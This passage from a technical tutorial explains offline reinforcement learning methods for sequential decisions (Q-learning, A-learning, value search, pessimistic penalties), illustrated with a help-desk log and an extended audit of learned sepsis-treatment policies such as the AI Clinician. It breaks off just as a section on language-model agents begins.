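Q-learning estimates these functions by regression, following the same steps as fitted Q-evaluation, except that it has to find the best action at each decision instead of being given one. On the two-decision support log, the regression for the second decision gives escalation after a bad turn 50%, against 30% for the other action. The two actions tie on the other tickets, so escalating those isn't worth the effort. These choices match the policy evaluated earlier, so the values carried back to the first decision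 again average 0.74 with the clarifying question and 0.62 without it, and the learned policy is to ask it.

Carrying back these values instead of the real outcomes matters because the value of an early action depends on what happens later. The real outcomes average 73.2% with the question and 59.6% without it, a gap of 13.6 points, compared with 12 with these values. The gap is larger because staff failed to escalate a fifth of the bad turns, and preventing a bad turn is worth more when staff handle it poorly.

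The maximum should cover only the actions possible for that case. Li, Freeman and Wang, in *Q-Learning Based Methods for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, give the example of an earlier therapy that rules out a later one. When a help desk case involves suspected fraud, a learner must consider only escalation.

Q-learning is easy to carry out and check with ordinary regression tools, but its guarantee holds only if the model at every decision is correct. Linear models are rarely correct at the earlier decisions.

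### Modelling only the difference between actions

To choose between two actions, an analyst needs only the difference between their expected outcomes. If customers with old accounts succeed more often whatever staff do, account age helps to predict success but not to decide whether to escalate. Good variables for the decision rule are ones that change the effect of the action. *Dynamic treatment regimes* (Laber, Lizotte and colleagues, 2010) makes this distinction for a trial of treatments for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder that collected over 360 measurements per child.

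A-learning, short for advantage learning, models this difference, $C(h)=Q(h,1)-Q(h,0)$, and leaves the rest of the Q-function flexible. One version, due to Robins, is g-estimation. It looks for the effect that, once subtracted from the outcomes of treated cases, leaves nothing for the treatment to explain. When the effect is a single number $\psi$, it solves

$$\sum_i \big\{A_i-\hat\mu(1\mid H_i)\big\}\big\{Y_i-A_i\psi-\hat\theta(H_i)\big\}=0,$$

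where $\hat\mu(1\mid H_i)$ is the estimated propensity and $\hat\theta$ is a model of the outcome without the action.

In the support log, 400 tickets took a bad turn. Staff escalated 320 of them and solved half of those, and they solved 30% of the other 80. With the correct propensity of 0.8, the equation becomes

$$320(0.2)(0.5-\psi-\hat\theta)-80(0.8)(0.3-\hat\theta)=64(0.2-\psi)=0.$$

The outcome model $\hat\theta$ cancels, so $\psi=0.2$ however wrong that model is. If $\hat\theta$ is correct at 0.3, the second term is zero, and $\psi=0.2$ for any propensity below 1. This is double robustness again, but here it applies to the estimated difference and requires the *form* of that difference to be correct.

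A-learning also differs in how it carries values back, keeping each ticket's real outcome and adding what the best action would have gained. Among the 500 tickets with the question, 20 bad turns were not escalated. Escalating would have gained 0.2 for each, so the total rises from 366 to $366+20\times0.2=370$, or 0.74 per ticket again.

Dynamic weighted least squares gets similar protection from an ordinary weighted regression. *Recent advances in doubly-robust weighted ordinary least squares techniques* (Ahmadi Nadi and Wallace, 2025) reviews ten years of work on it. The recommended weight is $|a-\hat\mu(1\mid h)|$, which counts a case more heavily when its treatment was less likely given its history. In the support log, a ticket with a bad turn gets a weight of 0.2 if staff escalated it and 0.8 if they did not. Before weighting, 68% of escalated tickets and 15% of the others had a bad turn.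 After weighting, the figure is 36% in both groups, so an error in modelling how bad turns affect success is no longer mistaken for an effect of escalation. The original method handled only continuous outcomes and two treatments, but later versions cover doses, several treatments and survival times.

### Searching among simple policies

In value search, the analyst picks a class of policies, such as "escalate after $c$ failed answers", estimates the value of each one, and keeps the one with the highest estimate. The search can only find policies in that class, but a wrong outcome model no longer determines the form of the rule.

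Wang and Tom describe a version, published in 2013 by Baqun Zhang, Tsiatis and others, that scores each policy with a doubly robust estimate. Strictly, the outcome model in that estimate should be refitted for every candidate policy, because it predicts what happens if the rest of the candidate policy is followed. Zhang's team instead fitted Q-learning once and reused its predictions. These predictions assume the best later actions, so they are only approximate for most candidates. They are close to correct for policies near the best one, and they still make the estimate more precise than weighting alone.

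| Method | What must be right | What offers a second chance |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The whole Q-function at every decision | Nothing |
| A-learning and weighted least squares | The difference between actions at every decision | Either the propensities or the model of the outcome without the action |
| Value search with a doubly robust value | The class must contain a good policy | Either the propensities or the outcome models |

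Laber and colleagues note that direct searches usually give more variable estimates than methods built on outcome models. The search is also harder because the estimated value jumps when a small change in a threshold changes the action for a few cases at once. *Robust estimation of optimal dynamic treatment regimes with nonignorable missing covariates* (Sun, Fu and Su, 2025) adapts direct search to records where measurements are missing for reasons related to their values, as happens when doctors test some patients more closely than others. It combines the search with flexible outcome models and weights that correct for the missing measurements.

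### How much wrong models cost

*Q- and A-Learning Methods for Estimating Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Schulte, Tsiatis and colleagues, 2012) compared the two methods in simulations. With one decision, 200 patients and correct models, Q-learning estimated one part of the treatment effect far more precisely than A-learning, but the resulting policies performed nearly equally well. Q-learning's policy achieved 97% of the best possible value and A-learning's achieved 95%. When the outcome model was badly wrong, Q-learning's policy did about 10% worse than A-learning's. When the outcome and propensity models were both wrong, neither method was consistently better.

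A harder simulation modeled two decisions about starting HIV therapy, based on counts of CD4 immune cells. The treatment effect was simple, but the full Q-functions were more complicated. Each dataset had 1,000 patients.

| | Best policy | Q-learning | A-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat at the start if the count is below | 250 | 199.7 | 249.1 |
| Treat at six months if the count is below | 360 | 320.2 | 360.1 |
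| Average count after a year | 1,120 | 1,117.1 | 1,119.9 |

A rule's average outcome can hide errors in its decisions. Q-learning's thresholds were far from the true ones, but the average outcome was only slightly worse. At the start, its rule wrongly withheld therapy from 4.4% of patients, most of whom were close to the true threshold, where treatment makes little difference. But only about 9% of patients should have started therapy at that point, so the rule missed nearly half of the patients it should have treated.

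The setup behind these results favors A-learning, because Schulte and colleagues gave both methods the correct form for the difference between actions. With real data, the analyst has to guess that form too.

They also applied both methods to STAR\*D, a depression trial with 4,041 patients. Patients who did not improve enough on a first drug could switch to another treatment or add one. The trial randomised them only among the options within the approach they preferred, so the data comparing switching with adding are observational. The analysis covered 795 patients at the first of these decisions and 330 at the second.

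At the second decision, both methods recommended switching for everyone. At the first, both recommended switching unless symptoms had been falling quickly, but Q-learning put the cutoff at a slope of −1.09 on the symptom scale and A-learning put it at −1.66. The analysis demonstrates the methods well but is weak evidence about depression treatment. A-learning's confidence intervals for the first decision were also compatible with no difference between the options, and the analysis left out patients who dropped out, which can cause the same kind of bias as discarding short conversations.

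### Why the best action looks too good

Near-ties do little harm to a policy's true value, but they bias the estimate of that value upward when the analyst computes it from the same data. In the support log, 100 tickets with the question and no bad turn were escalated and 300 were not, and the true success rate is 80% for both. In a new sample of the same size, chance might give 83% and 79%, or 78% and 81%. Taking the maximum would then give 83% or 81%, both above the true rate.

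If two actions are equally good and the difference between their unbiased estimates has standard error $\sigma$, the larger estimate is too high by $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.4\sigma$ on average. Here $\sigma$ is 0.046, so the bias is 1.8 points, and Q-learning would value the best policy at about 0.755 on average instead of 0.74. The bias grows with the number of actions. With 25 equally good actions and 100 tickets for each, the action with the highest estimate would seem to succeed about 88% of the time.

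Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for this bias. Suppose a larger log has 100 types of problem, each with 100 escalated tickets and 100 others, and every true success rate is 80%. Picking the action with the higher observed success rate for each type gives an average estimate of 82.3%. Averaging over 100 types reduces the chance errors but not the bias, so the standard error is only 0.33 points. A typical 95% interval runs from 81.6% to 82.9%, well above the true 80%. With four times as many tickets of each type, the bias and the standard error both halve, so the estimate is still as many standard errors too high.

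Statisticians call this non-regularity. In large samples, the estimated maximum behaves like an ordinary average when one action is clearly better, but its distribution abruptly changes shape when two actions tie. Laber and colleagues point out that treatment effects in most clinical trials are small relative to the noise, and near-ties behave much like ties in samples of realistic size, so the problem can arise even if exact ties are rare. It affects the regression for every decision before the last, because each of those regressions uses the carried-back maximum as its outcome.

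The analyst can correct the estimated value by learning the policy on one half of the log and evaluating it on the other. In the example with 100 problem types, luck in the first half doesn't affect the second, so the estimate would again centre on 80%. Double Q-learning applies a similar idea during training by using one set of estimates to choose the action and another to value it.

Confidence intervals for the effect of an early action need a different correction. The usual bootstrap resamples the log many times to see how much an estimate varies. *Weighted Q-learning for optimal dynamic treatment regimes with nonignorable missing covariates* (2023) explains that this fails when two actions are nearly tied, because the estimate does not vary smoothly with the data. If chance has produced a gap between two equally good actions, the bootstrap resamples the log as if that gap were real.

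The $m$-out-of-$n$ bootstrap draws smaller resamples. They are noisier, so an accidental gap matters less, and the analyst then rescales the spread to the full sample size. *Using Pilot Data to Size Observational Studies* (2022) gives the formula

$$m=n^{\frac{1+\kappa(1-p)}{1+\kappa}},$$

where $p$ is the share of cases with tied actions at the next decision and $\kappa$ controls how strongly the method reacts. In the support log, 600 of the 1,000 tickets have tied actions, so with $\kappa=0.1$ each resample has about 686 tickets. A real analyst doesn't know $p$. *Measurement error and precision medicine* (2019) estimates it by counting the people whose confidence interval for the effect of treatment includes zero.

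Another approach shrinks small estimated differences towards zero before taking the maximum. Laber and colleagues show that this reduces the bias, but shrinking too much can do far more harm than not shrinking at all. They instead propose an adaptive interval that widens when many cases are close to a tie.

### Penalising actions the log rarely shows

A learner that picks the action with the highest estimated value is especially likely to favor rare actions by mistake, because their estimates are the noisiest. Suppose staff have tried a refund after a bad turn on only four tickets of each problem type, and the true success rates are 30% for refunds and 50% for escalation. The chance that at least three of the four refunds succeeded is 8.4%, so the learner would wrongly prefer refunds for about eight of 100 problem types. In a long sequence, the learner can also choose plans that depend on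 situations the log hardly covers.

Pessimistic methods in offline reinforcement learning subtract a penalty that grows with uncertainty. Suppose the penalty is $1.5/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is now the number of logged cases for that history and action. Escalation, with 80 tickets, scores $0.5-0.17=0.33$. A refund that worked four times out of four scores $1-0.75=0.25$, so the learner escalates.

The penalty buys a guarantee. Let $\Gamma(a)$ be a penalty at least as large as the error in $\hat Q(a)$ for every action, let $\hat a$ be the action with the highest penalised score, and let $a^*$ be the truly best action. Then

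$$Q(\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat Q(\hat a)-\Gamma(\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat Q(a^*)-\Gamma(a^*)\;\ge\;Q(a^*)-2\Gamma(a^*).$$

The loss is at most twice the penalty on the *best* action. The log can therefore contain almost no examples of bad actions without weakening the bound, as long as it covers the good ones. Without the penalty, the bound would also include the error for whichever action the learner chose. If the log hardly contains the best action, the bound is weak, and the learner will probably choose an action that is more common in the log.

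Methods differ in where they apply the penalty. Conservative Q-learning, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains the Q-function to give lower values to actions in general and higher values to the logged ones. Model-based methods learn to predict what follows each action and reduce the reward where those predictions are uncertain.

None of this protects against hidden confounders. In the log with unrecorded severity, staff took each action 500 times, so both actions get the same small penalty of 0.07. The learner still selects the worse policy, which is never to escalate.

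### A pessimistic method for treatment regimes

Most offline reinforcement learning methods assume that the current state contains everything relevant. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *POLAR*, developed a pessimistic method that uses the full history, as a treatment regime does. It first fits a separate model for each decision, predicting the patient's next state from the history and the treatment. For every history and treatment, it then calculates a bound $\Gamma_k$ on the error in that prediction and replaces the estimated reward $\hat r_k$ with

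$$\tilde r_k(h_k,a_k)=\hat r_k(h_k,a_k)-c\,\Gamma_k(h_k,a_k).$$

The policy starts by choosing actions at random. In each round, the algorithm estimates the Q-function under the penalised model and shifts probability towards the actions with higher values.

The guarantee applies to the final policy, whereas many earlier results concern an average over training or an ideal policy that the algorithm may not reach. The log only has to cover the histories and actions that the best policy would produce. If the transitions follow a linear model and training runs long enough, the loss shrinks roughly in proportion to $K^2/\sqrt n$ for $K$ decisions and $n$ patients, and provably no method can do much better in the worst case. Halving the loss therefore takes about four times as many patients, and doubling the number of decisions without increasing the loss takes about sixteen times as many.

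A simulation tested POLAR on a problem with three decisions and two actions. When the logging policy chose the best action 95% of the time, the log contained few examples of the other action, and every penalty tested beat having no penalty, whatever the sample size. When the logging policy chose the best action only 55% of the time, small penalties worked best and large ones made the learned policy too cautious. In small samples, POLAR did better than five other methods, including MILO, which stays close to imitating the log. Ordinary Q-learning caught up when the sample reached 100,000 patients.

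The team also used records of 16,265 sepsis patients, limited to the first three decisions, with 25 possible treatments at each. They trained on half the patients and evaluated on the other half, across 200 random splits. POLAR had the highest estimated value with $c=20$, and a penalty of 50 was too strong. MILO's choices closely resembled the doctors' but had a lower estimated value. Q-learning recommended very large doses of blood-pressure drugs at the first decision, which the team considered dangerous.

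These values are importance sampling estimates, so poor overlap and hidden confounders can make them unreliable. Choosing $c=20$ because it scored highest also reintroduces a little maximisation bias, unless the analyst checks the choice on patients whose data weren't used to make it. The simulation is better evidence that pessimism helps, because there the team could calculate each policy's true value.

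### How far to depart from the log

A developer can copy the logged behaviour, change it a little, or look for the best policy the data seem to allow. Copying is reasonable when the decision-makers were good and the log contains little data, or when the recorded outcomes are unreliable. It is also safer when staff acted on something that nobody recorded, as in the hidden-severity example. But a copied policy is unlikely to do much better than the people it copies, and it can fail badly if it learns from side effects of their decisions.

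The two-decision log shows how much a small change can achieve:

| Policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Current practice | 0.664 |
| Escalate after every bad turn and no other, change nothing else | 0.680 |
| Always ask the question, change nothing else | 0.732 |
| Make both changes | 0.740 |

Always asking the question gives 6.8 of the 7.6 points available. Estimating this gain also requires much weaker assumptions than estimating the rest, because staff asked the question at random. The value of always asking is therefore the average outcome of the tickets where they asked, regardless of why they later escalated some of them. The estimate of the remaining 0.8 points depends on having recorded every reason for escalating. Even if a hidden confounder explained all of the apparent benefit of escalation, the gain from asking would remain.

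Full optimisation makes most sense when the logged actions were random or their reasons are well recorded, the log covers good alternatives, and there is enough data to evaluate the learned policy separately. Otherwise it seems wiser to first make the changes with the largest and best-supported benefits, and keep the existing behaviour elsewhere.

Mistakes are also easier to find in a simple policy. A supervisor can read "ask first, then escalate after a bad turn" and object to it. If a learned rule said to escalate only when staff had written an internal note, the supervisor would quickly spot the problem, but could miss it if the same rule were inside a neural network. Wang and Tom restrict their tutorial to simple models partly because complicated rules are hard to put into practice and do little to inform the design of later trials.

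A decision rule can be simple even if parts of the model behind it are complex. A-learning, for example, can use a flexible model for the outcome and a short formula for the difference between actions. For complex models, Schulte and colleagues suggest fitting a small decision tree to the model's predictions and checking whether the factors driving the recommendations make scientific sense. The tree only approximates the original model, so a developer who deploys the tree instead should evaluate the tree itself.

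## Auditing a learned policy: the case of sepsis treatment

A learned policy has to be checked before anyone acts on it. Researchers have had the most practice checking policies for treating sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages organs. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Doctors disagree about how much of each to give and when, so hospital records show different choices for similar patients.

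### The AI Clinician

In 2018, researchers at Imperial College London and several American institutions presented the AI Clinician, a policy that recommends doses of both treatments. They learned it from 17,083 admissions in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston teaching hospital, in four steps:

1. They summarised each patient's condition every four hours, for up to 72 hours, using 48 variables such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm sorted these summaries into 750 states.
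2. They divided the doses of each treatment into five levels, starting with none, which made 25 possible combinations.
3. They counted how often each combination led from one state to another, leaving out transitions that occurred fewer than five times.
4. They calculated the best combination in each state, with a reward of +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. Each four-hour step reduced the weight of the final outcome by 1%.

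The team built 500 versions of this model, each from a different sample of 80% of the patients. It estimated each policy's value on the remaining patients with self-normalised importance weights, and kept the policy whose 95% confidence interval had the highest lower limit. It then tested that policy on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive care units, using records from Philips.

The median estimated value there was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. Without discounting, a survival rate of $p$ would give a value of $100p-100(1-p)$, so these values would correspond to survival rates of 92% and 78%. Discounting pulls the values towards zero, and 84% of these patients actually left hospital alive. The policy recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while the doctors gave them 17% of the time. Mortality was lowest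 among patients whose doses happened to be close to the policy's recommendations.

The team picked the best of 500 policies before testing it on the Philips data, so that selection could not inflate the 84.5. But hidden confounding and poor overlap could affect both databases in the same way.

### The critics and the reply

The developers had also estimated the value of giving nobody any drugs. In most of the 500 models, this policy appeared to do better than the doctors. In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) asked how it could be better not to treat patients with sepsis, and suspected a fault in the model or the evaluation.

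The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) that the estimate for this policy comes only from patients who received no drugs, and that these were the healthiest patients. The evaluation softened each policy by 1%, so other patients also counted, but very little. Other things being equal, a patient whose treatment differed from the policy's in one four-hour block counted about 1/2,400 as much as one whose treatment always matched.

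Komorowski and colleagues argued that this bias did not explain the AI Clinician's result, because a policy that benefited from it would recommend no drugs, and theirs recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. This shows that the AI Clinician differs from a no-drug policy, but its estimate could still come from a small and unusual group of patients. Gottesman and colleagues had found this problem with another learned sepsis policy.

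The reply reports that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment, which leaves 237 states where 5% or fewer had. A patient whose treatment matched the policy in one of those 237 states would get a weight of about 20 or more from that decision alone, and about 400 or more from two such decisions. The reply doesn't report how many patients carried most of the weight or how ill they were.

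The developers also simulated the doctors' policy in their model and got a mortality of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the records. A model built by counting what happened under usual care should reproduce the average results of that care, so the agreement is only weak evidence that the model is right about treatments doctors seldom gave.

Jeter and colleagues had tried to reproduce the system with 5,366 patients and one-hour steps. Their version recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. The developers objected that this was a different model and that a single patient proves little. Jeter and colleagues' sample also included only patients who had received both treatments, which nobody running a trial could know at enrolment. This restriction leaves out many decisions about whether to start a drug at all.

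Jeter's objection to the four-hour blocks is stronger. Averaging can hide the drop in blood pressure that prompted clinicians to give a vasopressor, much as it hid the reasons for insulin changes in the records Frost and colleagues studied. The developers agreed that four hours was a coarse interval.

Both teams found problems with the comparison of mortality by dose. Jeter and colleagues pointed out that patients who received more than the policy recommended may have been sicker to begin with. Komorowski and colleagues added that the comparison averaged the dose gap over each patient's stay, so a patient who got a litre more than recommended and later a litre less counted as a perfect match. They described the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" to be a medical device.

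### Ten policies and 17,550 evaluations

*Position* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) measured how much such results depend on the analyst's choices. It used nearly the same Boston data, but removed a variable recording the fluid given in each block, because the fluid was part of the action the policy had to choose. It compared five naive policies, a neural network that imitated the doctors, and four reinforcement learning methods.

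The first of the three rewards gave +100 for survival and −100 for death. The second combined survival with changes in organ failure and in lactate, a blood marker of poor oxygen supply. The third subtracted points at every step according to NEWS2, an early-warning score, and one more point for death. With nine measures, 13 patient groups and five random seeds, this made $10\times3\times9\times13\times5=17{,}550$ evaluations.

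The table gives the estimates for all test patients under the NEWS2 reward, where values closer to zero are better. The doctors' actual average was −4.39.

| Policy | Self-normalised weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Naive rule called "weight" | −3.78 | −0.30 |
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Maximum doses | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| Alternating doses | −4.58 | −0.54 |
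| Imitation of the doctors | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| Deep Q-network | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 |
| Implicit Q-learning | −5.83 | −0.51 |
| BCQ | −4.58 | −1.54 |

A naive rule has the best weighted estimate, although its doses almost never matched the doctors'. Random dosing also has a better estimate than the doctors' own dosing. Three quite different policies have exactly the same estimate, −4.58, which could happen if the same few patients had nearly all the weight in each.

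The doubly robust column looks even less believable. It puts every policy far above the doctors, and it ranks giving every patient the maximum doses second, while weighting ranks that policy ninth. The clearest sign of error is the estimate of −0.36 for the imitation policy, since a good copy of the doctors should score close to their real average of −4.39. Because the estimate is so far off in a case where we roughly know the answer, the rest of the column is useless for choosing a policy.

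The best method also changed with the reward. Luo and colleagues counted a "win" each time a policy came first on a measure. The deep Q-network, which does not penalise rare actions, won most often under the NEWS2 reward, and conservative Q-learning won most often under the survival reward. Under the organ-failure reward, imitation won more often than every reinforcement learning method. These counts favour imitation somewhat, because four of the nine measures score similarity to the doctors' choices.

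Luo and colleagues saw more promise in some groups of patients. Among those whose risk scores fell quickly but unevenly, conservative Q-learning had an estimated value of −1.90, compared with −3.01 for imitation and −3.41 for the doctors. But random doses also had a higher estimated value than the doctors in this group, at −3.14. And nobody can know on arrival whose score will fall quickly, so a hospital couldn't use the result to decide which patients to treat with the policy.

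### Why small propensities do so much damage

The hospital did not record the probability of each treatment, so the team had to estimate it. Importance weights divide by these estimates, so errors matter most when the probability is small. If the true probability is 0.02 and the estimate is 0.01, the weight doubles from 50 to 100. The same 0.01 error at a probability of 0.50 changes the weight by only about 2%. These errors multiply across the treatment decisions in a long stay.

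Luo and colleagues argue that the propensity model is least accurate where its probabilities are smallest, which is where accuracy matters most. They support this with a plot in which treatments with low estimated probabilities have high losses. But the loss is minus the logarithm of the estimated probability, so a low probability means a high loss by definition. Even if the model is perfect, a treatment with a true probability of 1% has a high loss whenever a doctor chooses it. The plot therefore can't show that the small probabilities are wrong, though small errors in them would be enough to distort the estimates.

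A standard remedy is calibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities to match observed frequencies. Here it pushed more of the probabilities towards 0 and 1 and made the largest weights even larger. Some naive policies still scored higher than the doctors. Under two of the rewards, the outcome models, which form the other half of the doubly robust estimates, made their largest errors where they predicted high values. The team concluded that these models had not captured which patients would survive.

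The AI Clinician's developers had seen some of this sensitivity. When they held the policy fixed and tried 500 different models of the doctors' behaviour, the lower confidence limit on the policy's value was above the upper limit on the doctors' value for only 66.4% of the models.

Even two decisions can produce extremely large weights. The largest in Rhee's stroke registry was $9.8\times10^{14}$, so the fitted model must have assigned that patient's actual treatments a combined probability of about one in $10^{15}$ or less.

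### What covariate balance can test

If the propensities are right, weighting should make patients who received different treatments alike in everything recorded before treatment, such as age and blood pressure. Epidemiologists call this covariate balance. They check it by dividing the difference between the groups' averages for each variable by that variable's standard deviation, and often accept a value below 0.25.

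Spear and colleagues applied this check to the usual sepsis data in July 2026. The gaps stayed above 0.25. Weighting made patients more alike for only the first two or three of up to 18 steps. When fluids were the only treatment, which reduced the possible actions from 25 to five, it did so for the first four or five steps. At later steps, the variance of some weights was too large for the computer to represent.

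Capping and self-normalising, the usual remedies for extreme weights, concealed the problem without fixing it. If every weight reaches the cap, all patients count equally, and the weighted comparison is the same as the unweighted one. Self-normalising has a similar effect when only one or two patients received a given treatment sequence. An analyst who checks balance with capped weights could therefore get a reassuring result because the weights no longer adjust the comparison.

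There is also a flaw in how the study compares patients after the first decision. Let $X_k$ be a variable recorded just before decision $k$. With correct propensities and no hidden confounding,

$$E\left[\frac{1\{A_1=a_1,\dots,A_k=a_k\}}{\prod_{j\le k}\mu(A_j\mid H_j)}\,X_k\right]=E[X_k(a_1,\dots,a_{k-1})].$$

The right-hand side is the average $X_k$ would have if everyone had received the *earlier* treatments $a_1,\dots,a_{k-1}$. If those treatments worked, this average should differ between two groups with different earlier treatments, but Spear and colleagues expect it to be the same.

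In the two-decision support log, after correct weighting, 20% of tickets that received a question and then an escalation have a bad turn, compared with 60% of those escalated without a question. This gap is a real benefit of asking. The valid comparison is between tickets with the same first action. Among those that received the question, the weighted share of bad turns is 20% whether or not staff escalated. Some of the imbalance in the sepsis study may therefore be a treatment effect, in addition to noise and errors in the propensity model.

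Spear and colleagues also argue that the check can detect hidden confounding, though they say they did not investigate this. For a single decision and recorded variables $X$,

$$E\left[\frac{1\{A=a\}}{\mu(a\mid X)}\,X\right]=E\left[\frac{P(A=a\mid X)}{\mu(a\mid X)}\,X\right]=E[X].$$

This holds whenever $\mu$ is the correct probability given $X$, whatever else influenced the decision. Their argument would require checking balance on the missing variable, which nobody can do.

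In the help desk example, staff could see how severe a ticket was, but the log recorded only whether the customer had marked it urgent. After weighting by the correct propensity given that mark, 65% of both the escalated tickets and the others are marked urgent, so the two groups are perfectly balanced on the mark. But 72.5% of the escalated tickets are severe after weighting, compared with 24.8% of the others. Escalation therefore still appears to lower the success rate by 8 percentage points, when it actually raises it by 12.5.

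If cases with the same earlier treatment are imbalanced before a decision, the propensity model is wrong or the weights are too noisy. Even good balance can't show that the log contains every reason for a decision. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) considers it likely that the doctors in these sepsis records used information the database lacks.

### A policy that gives sicker patients less

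Doctors sometimes stop vasopressors because the goal of care for a dying patient has changed to comfort, but the records do not label these cases. In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) warn that a model could learn from these cases to give the sickest patients less treatment, a problem they call toxic mimicry.

An imitation model that could see a patient's previous doses predicted the doctors' doses much better than a reinforcement learning model that could not, with a mean squared error of 0.0098 compared with 0.0742. Fitted Q-evaluation also gave the imitation model a slightly higher value, 65.3 compared with 63.4.

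Ren and Liao then changed the patients' measurements to see how the recommended doses changed. When they raised lactate, which is a reason for more treatment under the guidelines, the reinforcement learning model increased total treatment by about 10%. The imitator reduced it by about 15%, then partly reversed this reduction at the highest lactate levels. In another test, they lowered blood pressure, either alone or while also raising heart rate and lactate. The reinforcement learning model responded more strongly to the combined deterioration, but the imitator responded almost the same way in both cases. On newer records from the same hospital, the imitator recommended less vasopressor when all three measurements worsened.

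This kind of test is useful because it can reveal a dangerous response that ordinary scores miss, but the results are preliminary. Both tests used a single training run of each model, and the lactate test combined fluids and vasopressors into one number, so it can't show which of them fell. Changing lactate alone can also produce a combination of measurements that no real patient would have.

The explanation is less certain than the behaviour, because Ren and Liao did not identify the comfort-care patients or retrain the imitator without them. They followed the AI Clinician's data preparation, which excluded patients who had received vasopressors, were off them by the end of the recorded period, and died within a day of that point. If they kept this rule, many comfort-care patients were already excluded from the data. The imitator may instead have learned to copy previous doses, as in the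 causal confusion that de Haan and colleagues described.

That exclusion rule can bias a learned policy. Every patient it removes received vasopressors and died, so removing them makes vasopressors look safer. This could partly explain why the AI Clinician tends to recommend more vasopressor.

### From records to the bedside

A 2025 study called OVISS examined the narrower question of when doctors should start vasopressin in patients with septic shock who are already receiving noradrenaline, another vasopressor. According to The Bottom Line's critical review, *OVISS*, the researchers screened 499,596 admissions, included 14,453 patients and trained the policy on 3,608 of them. The four datasets came from California, Boston, the UPMC hospital system and intensive care units across the US.

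The policy chose only when to start vasopressin, not the dose. Records can support that choice more easily than a choice among 25 dose combinations at every step, but confounding remains a risk. If some doctors keep vasopressin as a last resort for patients who look worse than their measurements suggest, starting early will appear to save lives even if the timing makes no difference.

The AI Clinician's developers planned to try it in British hospitals, according to the news report *AI clinician can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients*. Two observational bedside studies, XP1 and XP2, followed. Such studies can show whether the software works on live data and how often doctors agree with it, but not whether patients do better.

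None of the sepsis studies above randomly assigned patients to a learned policy, so the evidence that such policies would save lives still comes from medical records. Ren and Liao wrote in August 2026 that clinical use "remains far from reality".

### An audit list

An auditor can apply the lessons of the sepsis work to any learned policy. None of the checks below needs a new experiment.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
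|---|---|---|
| Naive policies, such as no treatment, maximum treatment and random choices | An estimator that ranks absurd policies above experts | Errors that affect only plausible policies |
| An imitation of the logged decisions | An estimator that gets a roughly known value wrong, or a learned policy that adds nothing | Unrecorded reasons, since the estimate for the copy can match the experts' results even if the copy would do worse |
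| At least two kinds of estimator | Faulty weights or a faulty outcome model, if the estimates disagree | Errors that the estimators share, including hidden confounding |
| Other rewards and time steps | A ranking that depends on an arbitrary choice | A fault common to every version |
| Effective sample size, largest weights and balance | An estimate that comes from a few cases, or a poor propensity model | Anything the log omits |
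| Changing one input at a time | Responses that contradict established knowledge | Whether outcomes would improve |
| Expert review of disagreements | Dangerous recommendations and reasons missing from the log | Mistakes that the experts share |
| Data from another site | Local habits and chance patterns in the training data | Confounding that is the same at both sites |

The estimators should have as little in common as possible. In Rhee's study, a doubly robust estimate with capped weights differed from fitted Q-evaluation by 0.055, above the study's limit of 0.02. With a reward adjusted for confounding, the gap fell to 0.007. But capping the weights shrinks the doubly robust correction and moves the estimate closer to its outcome model. If fitted Q-evaluation uses a similar model, the two can agree because neither relies much on the weights. Adding an estimate based on weighting alone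 makes this easier to detect.

Disagreement between estimators can also change a clinical conclusion. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) compared always giving intravenous fluids with never giving them, using an organ-failure score where lower is better. One estimator gave overlapping intervals, 63.8 to 68.8 for always giving fluids and 62.4 to 71.9 for never giving them. Another, designed to account for hidden actions, gave 60.2 to 64.0 and 67.0 to 70.2, which clearly favours fluids. An auditor who ran only the second estimator would not know that the result depended on the method. If the policies use treatments that rarely appear in the log, it is better to report intervals like those Alif and colleagues calculated for ICU-Sepsis than to choose between estimators.

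It makes sense for the expert review to cover a random sample of the disagreements, plus those with the largest differences in dose. Reviewers should see what the doctor knew at the time, but not the outcome or which choice came from the policy. They should also ask what the data might be missing. In Jeter's example, the patient's doctors had tolerated very low blood pressure for over ten hours, and Komorowski and colleagues suspected a reason that the data didn't record. If reviewers often suspect such reasons, the developer should try to record them before training another policy.

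Ren and Liao tested their models on a second database, MIMIC-IV, but it comes from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-III and overlaps with it in time, so some patients may be in both. The Philips data were a more demanding test of the AI Clinician. In Boston, patients who received 1.2 litres less fluid than the system recommended had nearly twice the mortality, but Jeter and colleagues saw no such effect in the Philips data. Komorowski and colleagues attributed some of the difference to noise in the much smaller Boston test set.

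The auditor should choose the estimators, rewards and patient groups, and define what would count as a failure, before seeing any results. With thousands of possible evaluations, almost any policy will come first in some of them.

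## Applying the methods to language-model agents and their logs

The doctors in the sepsis records chose among 25 combinations of doses. A support agent built on a language model can send any text, and two replies that differ by one word count as different actions. This makes importance weights much harder to use. But the agent's logs can include the exact probability of everything the model writes, whereas a hospital can't record the probability of each choice its doctors make.

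### When every action is a piece of text

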